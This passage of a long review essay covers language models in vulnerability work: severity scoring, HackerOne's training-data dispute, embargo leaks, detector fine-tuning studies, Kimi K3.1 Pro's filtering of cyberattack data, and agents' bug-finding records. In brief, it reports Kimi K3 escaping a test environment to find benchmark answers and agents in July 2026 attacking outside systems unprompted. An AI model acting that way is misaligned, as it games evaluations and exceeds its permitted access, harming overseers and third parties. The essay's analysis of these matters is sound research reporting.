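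- **Confusing great damage with damage to a separate system.** CVSS has a rating called scope, which changes only if an attack crosses from one security authority to another. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker damage all the system files on a computer, but the scope is unchanged. All eight models got this wrong.
- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models often remarked that a report was incomplete and then chose a higher rating. To give a low rating, a model has to conclude that no worse attack exists, and reports rarely contain evidence for that.

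The models in the main test are old, but a smaller trial suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 still makes at least the first mistake. The trial used a report about a website that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1 out of 10. When another model instance rewrote the report with separate fields for what the test had shown and what the researcher claimed, Claude's score fell to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated outright that the researcher did not claim a takeover, had produced a score of 2.4.

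The score for a single flaw ranged from 2.4 to 6.1 depending on how the report described it. This was only one of four reports in the trial, and it is unclear which score was best. Huntr's published score for the flaw was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the models' "errors" in the main test may be defensible, and training on agreed scores would teach a model some of the researchers' exaggeration, because the researchers helped set those scores.

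### The dispute over HackerOne's testing agents

Anyone can train on the disclosed reports, as both of these studies did. HackerOne also holds a far larger private collection, which includes the rejected reports and the reviewers' reasons. In early 2026, researchers began to ask what the company was doing with it.

On 26 January, HackerOne (2026) announced Agentic PTaaS (penetration testing as a service). In a penetration test, a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. HackerOne's version uses AI agents for much of the work and human experts to check the findings. HackerOne described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing companies' systems. Researchers who had sent HackerOne their reports suspected that those reports had helped to train a competitor.

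SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* reports that Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, denied that the company trains generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through others. The article, which summarises reporting by The Register, adds that the competing platforms Bugcrowd and Intigriti also have policies against training AI models on researchers' data. It doesn't quote those policies, so it is hard to tell whether they are broader or narrower than HackerOne's.

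HackerOne's own commitment varies between documents. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) promises that the company will not train, fine-tune or otherwise improve generative AI on "confidential customer or researcher data". Its AI suppliers must follow the same rule and may not retain the data. This wording presumably does not protect reports that HackerOne has already published, since they are no longer confidential. *Hai Security & Trust*, the documentation for HackerOne's AI assistant, makes the same promise without the word "confidential". But it also says that HackerOne would ask the customer's permission if it ever considered training language models on confidential customer data, and it does not promise to ask the researcher.

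The commitment is also mainly about generative AI. Under HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026), the company needs a customer's consent to train generative models on the customer's input, but may use that input to train other machine-learning models, such as those that classify flaws. HackerOne has used such models for years. The commitment would therefore do little to reassure researchers who object to any automated learning from their work.

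Researchers' contract with HackerOne gives the company broad rights. Under the March 2025 version, researchers grant a permanent licence to use their data to provide and improve the company's services (HackerOne, 2025). The May 2026 version extends this to "our business purposes", including product development, and refers researchers to online documentation for how the company uses AI (HackerOne, 2026). The promise not to train is in that documentation, and the licence contains no such limit.

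None of this shows that HackerOne broke its promise. The company also sells penetration tests, and "exploit intelligence" could mean the results of earlier ones. "Trained and refined" might refer to changes in the agents' instructions and tools rather than to the underlying model. Agarwal's *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS* describes agents built around language models and tested on deliberately vulnerable applications, known CVEs and, with permission, customers' systems. It reports that about 88% of the findings on the company's benchmark were accurate, but doesn't identify any training data. HackerOne could settle much of the argument by defining both phrases.

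HackerOne's marketing revived the dispute over using bug-bounty reports as training data. Joel Margolis, who has hunted for bounties since 2017, criticised the company's changing account of its training data in an essay. According to a summary of the essay in *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, an August 2026 tl;dr sec newsletter, HackerOne first advertised its Continuous Testing product as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data and your prior H1 Bounty findings". The founders withdrew that claim after researchers objected. HackerOne's product page still describes the agents as trained on exploit intelligence.

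The newsletter's own view is that platforms would be foolish not to build testing agents from the data they hold, because a company that declined might lose business to one without such scruples. That incentive is a good reason to want a precise, enforceable promise, but it is weak evidence about what HackerOne has actually done.

### Learning from reports without training on them

HackerOne could keep the literal terms of its promise and still use past reports to improve its products. In the experiment with rejection reasons, for example, GPT-5 became much better at spotting invalid reports when it could look up old ones, without being trained on them.

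HackerOne describes several systems of this kind. Hai can look up how a customer's team handled similar reports and use that history to advise on a new one. Another agent flags similar reports across programmes and estimates whether a new report is valid. HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise* states that the company's triage system "learns from the submissions it processes". These descriptions support the critics' view that a system with a memory of past outcomes may benefit from researchers' work in much the same way as a trained model.

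The difference between looking up a report and training on it matters for confidentiality. Hai can retrieve only what its user is allowed to see, and it can no longer find a report once HackerOne deletes it from its database. A model trained on a report may retain parts of it and reveal them to another customer, and removing those parts is difficult. The promise not to train on reports therefore protects secrets fairly well, even if it does little to protect researchers' income.

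The threat to researchers also depends on what the system does with old reports. Margolis criticised HackerOne's triage agent, but tl;dr sec replied that an ordinary language model could do that job without special training, and that the agent threatens the work of HackerOne's triage staff more than that of researchers. The testing agents are a more direct threat to researchers. HackerOne says on its product page that a customer's earlier findings help determine what the agents test, and that it uses those findings only for that customer. If they include bounty reports, a researcher's old report could help an agent find the next flaw in the same product before the researcher does. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this helps, so the size of the threat is unknown.

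### Embargoed reports in hosted models

Maintainers face a related problem when they use language models themselves. If the picture library's maintainer pastes the private report into a public chatbot and asks for a fix, the company that runs the chatbot may keep the conversation and train a later model on it. That model might then reveal the flaw to someone else.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability handling for several large open-source projects, raised this on the oss-security mailing list on 28 April 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked how long users' conversations take to reach a new model and whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk. Stanley also suggested that maintainers not use language models to write fixes or announcements for flaws still under embargo.

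Dahlman (2026), replying the same day, thought that training was too slow to be the main danger. Many providers collect conversations from non-business users by default, but flaws disclosed to the security lists in question can stay under embargo for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Dahlman thought even 90 days was probably too short to train one. In the picture library's case, a conversation from early March could do harm through training only if the provider collected it, trained a model on it and released that model in the roughly six weeks before the fix came out.

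This reasoning is less reassuring for flaws that take many months to fix, and it would weaken if providers updated their models more quickly. It also doesn't mean that pasting in the report is safe. Dahlman refuses to put clients' data on shared services at all, because anyone who receives a secret might leak it. Dahlman also considered the surrounding software a greater risk than training, and quoted as an example a statement from the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, that its agent could read files without asking for confirmation. A maintainer who never pastes the report anywhere could still expose it by leaving it in a folder that such an agent can read.

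A business account whose provider stores nothing, like the arrangement HackerOne describes with its suppliers, should prevent the leak through training, but another person could still ask the same model to examine the same code. Jacob Bachmeyer argued on the list that another user who asks a similar question will probably get a similar answer, so maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. In reply, Tarreau (2026) reported increasingly working this way already.

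There is some evidence for this second route. In May, Bachmeyer (2026) recalled that Clemens Lang, of Red Hat's cryptography team, had described receiving duplicate reports of the same issue. Independent discovery is the more likely explanation, given how long training takes, though duplicates could in principle come from leaked conversations. Dahlman objected that the likelihood of independent discovery depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Anyone can probably find a flaw that a small model can spot on a home computer, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing may stay hidden for longer.

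## What models learn from training on vulnerability records

Researchers train models on vulnerability records for three main purposes: to classify text such as CVE descriptions and bug reports, to judge whether a piece of code contains a flaw, and to give agents practice on tasks that can be checked automatically by running the software. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model can learn that the phrase "out-of-bounds write" usually goes with a high severity score without being able to find such a write in an image library's code.

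### Classifying descriptions and bug reports

The NVD now leaves many records without a score, so a model that could predict the missing scores from the descriptions alone would be useful. Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, an open-weight model with 3.8 billion parameters, on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 records from 2024. The fine-tuned model assigned too many scores of 9.8. For comparison, they trained a much simpler program whose predictions are based only on which words and word pairs occur in the description. They also prompted Phi-3.5-mini without fine-tuning on a sample of 2,000 records.

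| Method | Severity level correct | Weakness type correct | All eight CVSS ratings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |
| Word-weighing program | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted only | 20.8% | 25.7% | 2.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the model rated 62% of the flaws critical, while the NVD had rated 13% critical and nearly half medium. Answering "Medium" every time would have more than doubled the model's accuracy on severity. A CVSS score follows from the eight ratings by a fixed formula, but the model's score matched its own ratings in only 3.4% of cases. After fine-tuning, they matched in 99.8%. The model had evidently learned how the scale works and how often the NVD's analysts use each part of it.

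There is less evidence that the model learned anything deeper, because the word-weighing program came within five percentage points of it on every measure in the table. Dixit and colleagues prompted only the small model, so we can't tell from the study whether a fine-tuned small model beats a prompted frontier model.

Many of the remaining errors come from what the descriptions leave out. The description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions both a "malicious user" and an administrative service. The fine-tuned model rated the flaw as needing no special privileges and scored it 9.8, while the NVD's analysts rated it as needing high privileges and scored it 7.2. They agreed on the other seven ratings. The model got exactly one rating wrong in about a quarter of the test records. It chose the right severity level for 62% of the records with the shortest descriptions and about 74% of those with longer ones.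 It named the right flaw type for only 7% of the 3,023 records whose type was outside the 100 most common. More training on similar descriptions might help with the rare types, but it can't supply facts missing from a description.

A related task is finding the security problems among a project's ordinary bug reports. Someone who reports that an image library crashes on a photo may not realise that the crash is a vulnerability. Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, used 41,940 reports from Chromium and 1,000 from each of four smaller projects. They fine-tuned four small models on the older half of each project's reports and tested them on the newer half. They gave the same test reports to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, along with a general definition of a security bug, but did not fine-tune either model. The table leaves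 out two of the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Average recall | Average precision | Recall on Chromium | Precision on Chromium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 74% | 22% | 91% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 23% | 26% | 32% | 8% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 36% | 75% | 74% | 83% |
| DistilGPT-2, fine-tuned | 20% | 23% | 79% | 84% |

Soltaniani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which prompted models catch more security bugs and fine-tuned models raise fewer false alarms. Gemini and DistilBERT fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1 had both low recall and low precision.

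The averages also give each project equal weight, although the projects differ greatly in how many security reports they provide for training. Chromium's training half contained 371, while those of the smaller projects contained between 24 and 82. On Chromium there was hardly any trade-off. Gemini flagged about 4,300 of the 20,970 test reports to catch about 400 of the 437 security reports. DistilGPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, flagged about 410 and caught about 345. On Camel, where it had 28 security reports to learn from, DistilGPT-2 caught one of the 46 security reports in the test set.

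Training on about 21,000 labelled reports from one project, fewer than 2% of them about security, was enough to make a small model very useful for that project. This was probably because the model could learn what counts as a security bug there. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and a current model would probably do better than they did if given only a definition. The small models were also up to 50 times faster than the prompted ones on the Chromium reports.

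### One failed attempt with HackerOne reports

Writing a useful analysis of a flaw is much harder than choosing a label for it. *Fine-Tuning a Security Vulnerability Analysis LLM*, an undated blog post by a security practitioner, describes an attempt to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write such analyses, using about 4,000 public HackerOne reports. This is a single case, and the author calls it a failure, but it is instructive because the scores looked very good at first.

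The author held back 197 reports for testing. The fine-tuned model followed the intended four-part layout in 96% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. The fine-tuned model's answers also shared far more words with the reference answers. But when the author read them, they found that the model had learned to repeat the same text across sections. Many of the downloaded reports lacked separate fields for the impact and the summary, so the author's software had filled several sections with the same text. The reference answers contained the same repetition, so copying it increased the number of shared words.

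The model also picked up a habit that the author had tried to discourage. About 43% of its answers contained the kind of step-by-step language researchers use to demonstrate a flaw, while none of the original model's did. Training on public bounty reports is therefore a very effective way to teach style, but this model showed no sign of having learned analysis from them. Cleaner data might have given a better result, but the improvement would still have been hard to detect with a test based on shared words.

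### Judging code: the "Semantic Trap"

A detector that reads code can also score well for the wrong reason. If a model flags the picture library's copying function as vulnerable, it may have detected the missing length check, or it may only have learned that functions that parse files and copy memory are often labeled vulnerable in the dataset. A test on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, like the one Ding and colleagues used, can distinguish these explanations, because the repaired function has a length check but still parses files and copies memory.

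Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, built two datasets to make this comparison. Both contain the same 24,747 flawed functions, taken from PrimeVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. In the paired dataset, the safe examples are 19,418 repaired versions of those functions. In the unpaired one, they are 19,418 unrelated functions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models on each dataset, all with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested every model on both. The results for Llama 3.1 are fairly typical:

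| Training data | Test data | Flawed functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | Unpaired | 85% | 24% |
| Unpaired | Paired | 97% | 94% |
| Paired | Paired | 78% | 68% |
| Paired | Unpaired | 82% | 83% |

Llama looks like a decent detector in the first row, but the second row shows that it also flags nearly every repaired function. Huang and colleagues call this failure the "Semantic Trap", in which the model recognises code that resembles vulnerable code but can't tell whether the vulnerability is there. Each of the five models trained on unpaired data flagged 94% or 95% of the repaired functions.

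That figure probably exaggerates the problem. The two datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, yet Llama flagged 97% of them in the paired test and only 85% in the unpaired one. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test data separately, so most of the vulnerable functions in the paired test had already appeared in the unpaired training data. Llama could then have memorised those functions as vulnerable and given the same answer for their nearly identical repaired versions. It would still have failed to notice the repairs, but it might flag fewer repaired functions in code it had never seen.

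The models trained and tested on pairs provide cleaner evidence, and they also did poorly. Judging by the published scores, about 57% of the functions in the paired test were flawed, so a program that called every function vulnerable would be right about 57% of the time. The five models were right 56% to 58% of the time, and their F1 scores of 59% to 68% were below the 73% that such a program would get. They did learn to flag flawed functions more often than repaired ones, by 5 to 11 percentage points. But this was of little use on unrelated code, where Llama flagged safe functions as often as flawed ones (last row of the table).

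Two further tests support the view that the models relied on surface features. When Huang and colleagues made changes that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming a function or inserting code that never runs, the models' F1 scores fell by 4 to 7 points. The models also did better when the repair had changed more of the text. One model, Qwen3, had an accuracy of 54% on the most similar pairs and 64% on the least similar, compared with 50% for guessing. This second result is weaker evidence because the correlation was very small and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, a human expert would also find small changes harder to judge.

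The researchers then trained the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, using example explanations written by a stronger model that was given the correct answers. This reduced false alarms considerably. After training on unpaired data, Llama flagged 65% of the repaired functions instead of 94%. But it also flagged only 69% of the flawed ones instead of 97%, so the gap grew from about 3 points to 5. The training had mostly made the model less likely to call any function vulnerable. Its explanations, like those of the other models, often misstated the order in which the code runs or described library functions as doing things they don't do.

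These models seem to have learned mainly what vulnerable code tends to look like, and only a little about what makes it vulnerable. This is partly due to the data. Even an expert couldn't reliably tell the two versions apart when a label is wrong or the deciding check is in a different function. The models were also small and had to answer without running anything, so the study's results apply more to this style of training than to what a current agent can do.

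### Practice on tasks that a computer can check

Running the software allows a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For the picture library, the task could be to produce a file that crashes the version from before April. An ordinary program would open the file with both the old version and the repaired one, and count the attempt as a success only if the old version crashed and the repaired one didn't.

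This is a stronger signal than a label, mainly because a model is much less likely to succeed by luck. A model that guesses whether a function is vulnerable will be right about half the time on balanced data, and training will reward whatever irrelevant feature prompted the guess. But a guessed file will almost never crash the old library without also crashing the new one. To succeed regularly, the model has to work out how the number in the file reaches the copy.

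Mistakes in the records also do less harm. If a commit labelled as a security fix only tidied the code, no file will pass the test. The model then learns nothing from the task, whereas training on the wrong label would teach it something false. The attempts also include failed routes, which public reports usually leave out.

Crashes are easy to detect, but the method needs a specially written test for a flaw that quietly reveals another user's data. It also needs a working copy of each old program, which takes a lot of effort to build. And a model may find a way to pass the test without doing the task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online. If a model did this undetected during training,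 the training would reinforce the cheating.

Companies now combine this kind of training with the older kinds. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, describes a model built for cybersecurity. Alibaba continued the model's pretraining, fine-tuned it on examples and then used reinforcement learning. A final score alone can't show which of these stages helped. Researchers have also reported that training on simulated hacking exercises makes open-weight models considerably better at such exercises.

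### General ability or specialised data

Most of the work of finding a flaw is ordinary programming. To confirm a suspected flaw in the picture library's parser, an agent has to trace a number through several functions, write a test file, run the library, and work out why the first attempt didn't crash it. A model that gets better at programming and at working through long tasks should therefore get better at finding flaws, even without training on more vulnerability records.

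*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, reports that eighteen months earlier, leading models had struggled with basic logic, could do little coding and routinely failed elementary security tasks. These abilities then all improved together, which fits the view that general ability drives security skill. But we would expect the same pattern if developers had been adding security data all along.

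Sultana and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though their specialist models were specialised in code rather than security. They fine-tuned five pairs of small models to detect flaws, each pair consisting of a general model and a related one trained mainly for programming. The general models did nearly as well as the specialists, and one of them, a small version of DeepSeek R1, achieved the best result, an F1 of 93%.

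Fine-tuning beat prompting in this study too, but the comparison wasn't fair because only the fine-tuned models received the commit messages, where developers may state that a change fixes a security flaw. The data also came from Big-Vul, which has many wrong labels, so the 93% is weak evidence of how well the model understands vulnerabilities.

Specialised knowledge matters in some cases. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, succeeded in one simulated network partly because it immediately recognised a flaw that had been public since 2017. Finding an unknown flaw depends less on remembering known ones, although knowing how similar programs have failed presumably helps an agent decide where to look.

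Kimi K3's results are the best argument for specialised data. In July 2026, NIST published an assessment with the UK AI Security Institute in which K3 scored 32% on an exploit-development benchmark. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But 41 of the tasks concerned the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on none of them. The strongest models in the comparison achieved it on an average of 20.

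K3 had come close to those models on general benchmarks, so a lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 lacked relevant training data. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Claude, a practice called distillation, those answers would have contained little about advanced exploits, because Anthropic blocks such questions. The testers had switched off such blocks on the American models, which revealed abilities that customers, and anyone distilling the public versions, would rarely see.

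This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. K3 and its rivals differ in size, design and training as well as exposure to exploits, and standard benchmarks may not have revealed a general weakness that matters in long, difficult tasks. A better test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in their security data. Moonshot published almost exactly that comparison three months later.

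### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with a great deal of further training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this included reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the open release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without those cuts. Constantin reports how the models did on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

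| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points without the cuts and by 48 with them. So about five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed, which is the strongest evidence here that general training drives these skills. It is also evidence against the idea that K3 was weak mainly because it had seen too few exploits. However, Moonshot's test differs from NIST's, and the released model might still fail on the browser tasks.

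The released model failed on 19% of the tasks and the uncut version on 9.5%, so the cuts doubled the number of failures. If the tasks that only the uncut version could solve were the hardest ones, specialised data may help most with the most difficult exploits, which would fit K3's results on the browser engine.

The comparison probably understates what filtering could do. Both versions started from K3, so both kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. The result also depends on what Moonshot counted as cyberattack material. If Moonshot left in CVE records and ordinary bug fixes, the released model could still learn from them how programs go wrong. Training a model from scratch without any of this material would be a more thorough test, but it would be expensive, and it might also make the model worse at writing secure code and at helping maintainers confirm vulnerability reports.

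The cuts worked by Moonshot's own standard, since the released model scored below V4.1-Flash and the version without cuts would have scored above it. But they do little to limit misuse, because an attacker can use V4.1-Flash instead, and 81% is still far beyond what K3 could do.

Filtering training data is still attractive for open-weight models because the other safeguards are weak, and a model that never learned a skill doesn't need to refuse requests to use it. TechInformed reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits during the government tests, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

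Someone with the weights can, however, try to put the missing skill back by fine-tuning. OpenAI tested the worst case in August 2025 by training its open-weight model gpt-oss for cyberattacks. The result was still less capable than o3, OpenAI's closed model of the time, because specialised training couldn't make up for gpt-oss's more limited general ability. That finding is less reassuring about K3.1 Pro, which has much more general ability to build on. The 90.5% roughly indicates how much someone could regain by restoring what Moonshot took out.

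## How well language-model agents find unknown flaws in real software

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a test whose designers already knew the answers. When an agent searches real software for unknown flaws, nobody knows how many exist, and someone has to check its reports afterwards. Agents have been able to run such searches without help since mid-2025. About nine in ten reports from the best agents are correct, but how many flaws they miss is far less certain.

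### From a target to a report

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used agents to look for flaws in operating systems, firmware and web applications, and found that the same sequence of steps worked for all of them. In slightly condensed form, it has four stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to look | A program, and some idea of which parts handle outside data | A few components and likely types of flaw | The flaw is in a part that the agent skipped |
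| Suspect a flaw | The code of one component | A claim that a certain input could do harm | A check elsewhere in the program makes the code safe |
| Confirm or reject | The claim and a working copy of the software | A proof of vulnerability, or a rejected claim | The agent can't run the software, or drops a real flaw |
| Report | The proof | A private report to the maintainer | Someone else has already reported the flaw, or the maintainer doesn't consider it a security problem |

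Bajaj and colleagues found that agents did better when they worked through such stages than when they were simply asked to find vulnerabilities in a program. Narrowing the scope and testing each suspected flaw on the running software also reduced false reports considerably. These lessons come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, but they fit what other teams report.

An agent can also be given a target it isn't allowed to test. XBOW, a company whose agent tests websites, had language models read the rules of bug-bounty programmes to decide where the agent could look. One programme removed XBOW because automatic scanners weren't allowed, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*.

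### Why a model shouldn't be the only judge of its findings

An agent can check a suspected flaw by asking a model to reread the code, or by running the software and observing what happens. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW's agent, strongly prefers running the software. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that he credited XBOW's success to deterministic validation, in which an ordinary program checks each finding in a fixed way, and advised people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

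For cross-site scripting, for example, XBOW's check opens the page in an automated browser and tests whether the injected script ran. XBOW does not follow that advice strictly, since some of its checks use a language model. Some flaws have no effect that a simple program can recognise.

The argument against self-checking is that a model that misread a function once may well misread it again. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured how well models judge their own reports. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on Conduit, their name for a production program whose flaws were not public at the time. Each model then reviewed its own reports in a separate session and discarded those it no longer judged correct.

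The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, but 680 of those were correct. In some cases, the model had kept another report of the same flaw, so nothing was lost. Counting each distinct defect once, the models discarded 455 real defects and kept 3,979, a loss of about a tenth. Even after this self-checking, between 5.5% and 34.5% of the remaining security reports, depending on the model, were false or could not be confirmed.

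A model can judge reported flaws accurately when it has evidence from running the software. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a submitted input triggered a given flaw, using the results of running it on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. The model's precision was 99.1% and its recall 97.2%. Simpler rules, such as requiring that the input crash the flawed version but not the repaired one, made more mistakes. Such rules can reject a valid input that reaches the same flaw by a route the fix didn't close.

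Even a reliable crash only proves that the software misbehaves. If the picture library crashed on a settings file that only its owner can edit, that would be an ordinary bug. An agent also has to show that an attacker could supply the input, and the agent and the maintainer often disagree about this.

### A scale for comparing the claims

Companies' announcements are hard to compare because they differ in how much people helped, how many reports were right and who checked. Lbath and colleagues, whose survey was led from NIST and appeared in November 2026, rate published results on all three. Their autonomy scale borrows its structure from the levels of automation for cars:

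| Level | What the system does | First shown for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | – |
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | – |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | January 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | June 2025 |
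| A5 | Also chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | July 2026 |

To reach a level, a system must earn at least correctness grade C1, which means that most of its results hold up. C2 means that they hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 means the same precision as C2 on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. The evidence grades are E1 for a company's own report, E2 for a report with details that others can check, and E3 for independent confirmation.

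Lbath and colleagues collected 53,057 sources and had agents search them, score the relevant ones and support each score with a quotation. Two of the researchers then reviewed the results and at first agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of 10 of the 16 most recent ratings. They explained how they wanted evidence scored, the agents rescored everything, and agreement rose to 15 of 16. Some improvement was to be expected, because the agents were by then applying the reviewers' preferences. The final map has 128 dated steps, of which 85 rest on direct evidence from real software.

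The June 2025 date for A4 depends on XBOW, whose staff reviewed the agent's reports before submitting them. If that case is excluded, unattended discovery dates from August 2025, when an agent for Android apps also reached expert precision, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, extended this to code that had long been audited in May 2026. The A5 rating is based on events in July 2026, when agents under evaluation attacked outside systems without being told to.

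These dates mark the best published result at each point, so they are a poor guide to what a typical agent could do. Many of the AI-written reports that maintainers received in 2025 were worthless.

### What the best-known results measured

**XBOW on HackerOne.** XBOW's agent submitted nearly 1,060 reports in 2025 and reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Lbath and colleagues calculate that companies judged 72% of the 886 closed reports genuine. XBOW's counts show what went into that figure:

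| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Acknowledged, mostly without a fix | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

The 72% includes the duplicates, which is reasonable for measuring the agent's ability, since a duplicate usually describes a real flaw that someone else reported first. But the company learns nothing new from a duplicate, and only 433 of the 886 reports (49%) were both genuine and new.

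The agent may have been right more than 72% of the time, because many of the "Informative" reports concerned problems that a programme's rules exclude. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before any company saw them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and may have removed some bad ones. The 72% therefore describes the agent and its reviewers together, and XBOW doesn't say how many reports they discarded.

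DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 with a final that allowed no human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source projects in which the organisers had placed flaws. Most were handmade variations on old flaws, so that models couldn't have memorised them. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score only slightly; a team that was right half the time lost 6%.

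The systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. Unlike XBOW's 72%, the 86% measures recall, the share of the planted flaws that the systems found.

The result also combines all seven systems, so it doesn't show how many flaws each one found. The organisers gave the systems working entry points for testing each project, which a researcher often has to build first. Two of the teams found their proofs purely by fuzzing, with language models in supporting roles. The systems also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence of what the systems could do outside a competition, although we can't know how many other real flaws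 they missed.

**AISLE and OpenSSL.** OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and experts have audited it for decades. On 27 January 2026, the OpenSSL project published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had reported. AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) quotes OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomas Mraz, confirming this. The project rated one high in severity, one moderate and ten low. Three dated from 1998–2000.

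AISLE's "12 of 12" is its share of the flaws in one OpenSSL release. The figure doesn't measure precision, since it would be the same if AISLE had sent OpenSSL 100 reports and 88 had been wrong. AISLE doesn't say how many of its reports were rejected. People also chose the targets and reviewed the reports and fixes, though AISLE says the review rarely changed anything. The result does show that a system built around AI could find flaws that experts had missed despite 25 years of scrutiny. AISLE had also reported three of the four flaws that OpenSSL announced the previous autumn.

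Anthropic used **Claude Mythos Preview** to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

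This is the strongest of the four results on precision, because the sample is large and outsiders did most of the checking. But the sample included only flaws the model rated as serious, so the error rate could be different for the other 16,800 or so.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts Anthropic's precision, citing a slightly different figure of 91.4%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and examined Anthropic's public list of findings about five months after the project began. The list had 2,736 entries, most of them still waiting for a fix. The 245 withdrawn entries outnumbered the 202 fixed ones but made up only 9% of the list, about what we would expect if 91% of the findings were correct. That share could still rise as maintainers work through the rest.

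Garrity's other comparisons are less favorable to the models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false and one was a bug with no security impact. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Models also overrated severity in the HackerOne and Huntr reports. An outside firm can confirm that a program misbehaves, but the maintainer may know why the flaw isn't serious.

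### What precision leaves out

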